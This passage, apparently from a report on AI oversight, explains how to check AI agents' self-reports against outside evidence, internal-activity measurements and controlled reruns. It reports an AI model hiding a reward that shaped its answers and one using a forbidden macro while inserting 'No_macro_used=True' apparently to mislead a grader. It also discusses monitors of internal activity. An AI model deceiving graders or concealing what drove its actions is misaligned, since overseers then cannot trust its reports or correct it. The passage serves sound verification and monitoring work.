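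One option is to change the model's internal activity and see whether its answer changes. In one experiment, a user asked Opus 4.6 for a random odd number, while its instructions included a formula that rewarded even ones. The model almost always answered with an even number and never mentioned the reward, but the descriptions did. The researchers edited the descriptions to say "penalty" instead of "reward", used the second copy to turn the edit into a change in internal activity, and applied that change to the model. It then gave odd numbers more often than after a random change. This is good evidence that the reward caused the error, which the answer alone would not have revealed. A similar edit, meant to change a planned rhyme from "rabbit" to "mouse", worked only about half the time.

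An outside record can also confirm a description. Early versions of Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English questions in Russian or another language. The descriptions suggested the model was treating the user as a native speaker of that language. The team then searched the training data and found faulty examples in which someone had translated the question into English but not the answer.

In *Circuits Updates*, Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026) describe another kind of tool, which picks out the concepts a model represents at its intermediate layers. The latest version filters out spurious words, so its output also needs checking.

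Such tools are becoming more important because models write down less of their reasoning. Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out the steps. OpenAI has reported that GPT-6 Astra's written reasoning is harder to monitor than that of GPT-5.6 Sol. Lindsey argues that this makes it more urgent to improve, test and deploy monitors that inspect a model's internal activity. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) cautions in its *Technical primer* (2026) that many monitoring techniques are new and that their limits are poorly understood.

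### What a self-report can be used for

A reasonable working rule is to use a self-report to decide where to look, and to treat it as a finding only once other evidence supports it. What that evidence has to be depends on the claim:

| Claim in the self-report | What it is useful for | What has to back it |
|---|---|---|
| An action or result: "I ran the tests and they passed" | Finding the right place in the record | The tool's own output, saved where the model can't edit it |
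| A reason: "I deleted the file because it was a duplicate" | Choosing what to test first | Reruns with the reason removed, compared with unchanged reruns |
| Internal processing: "I had the answer before I ran the tool" | Choosing what to measure inside the model | An internal measurement, confirmed by a second method or by changing the activity |
| A denial: "The hint didn't affect my answer" | Very little | A measured rate at which the model reports such influences when they are present |

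The first row needs only the claim checking already described for robot logs. For the second, an agent that can be restored to an earlier state is easier to test than a robot arm. In the file example, the investigator could restore the files and run the agent 20 times with the original files and 20 times with the supposed duplicate made clearly different. If the agent deletes the file just as often in both cases, the stated reason was probably wrong. If a robot model writes its reasoning before it moves, the investigator can edit that text to run the same kind of test.

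Wang proposes a further requirement for accounts of human decisions that also applies well to models. The evidence for an explanation should rule out weaker alternatives, such as a system that learns what the decision was and then writes a plausible reason for it. For an agent's self-report, the obvious alternative is an account from another model given the same transcript. If that account predicts the agent's behaviour equally well, the agent's own account deserves no extra trust for being a self-report.

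If an agent reports that it may have overwritten a file, someone can check in a minute, and little is lost if the report is wrong. But a denial is dangerous if it leads people to stop investigating. Builders should therefore make it easy for an agent to flag possible errors, and run the same checks even when it flags none.

The rule applies whether a false self-report is confabulated or deceptive. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues describe a training run in which Claude Mythos Preview had to complete a task without using macros. It used one anyway and included the line "No_macro_used=True" in its script. Text derived from its internal activity suggested that the line was meant to mislead the grader. If so, it was deception, and the developer should find out what in training encouraged it. But a program that searched the script for macros would have caught the false statement regardless of why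 the model wrote it.
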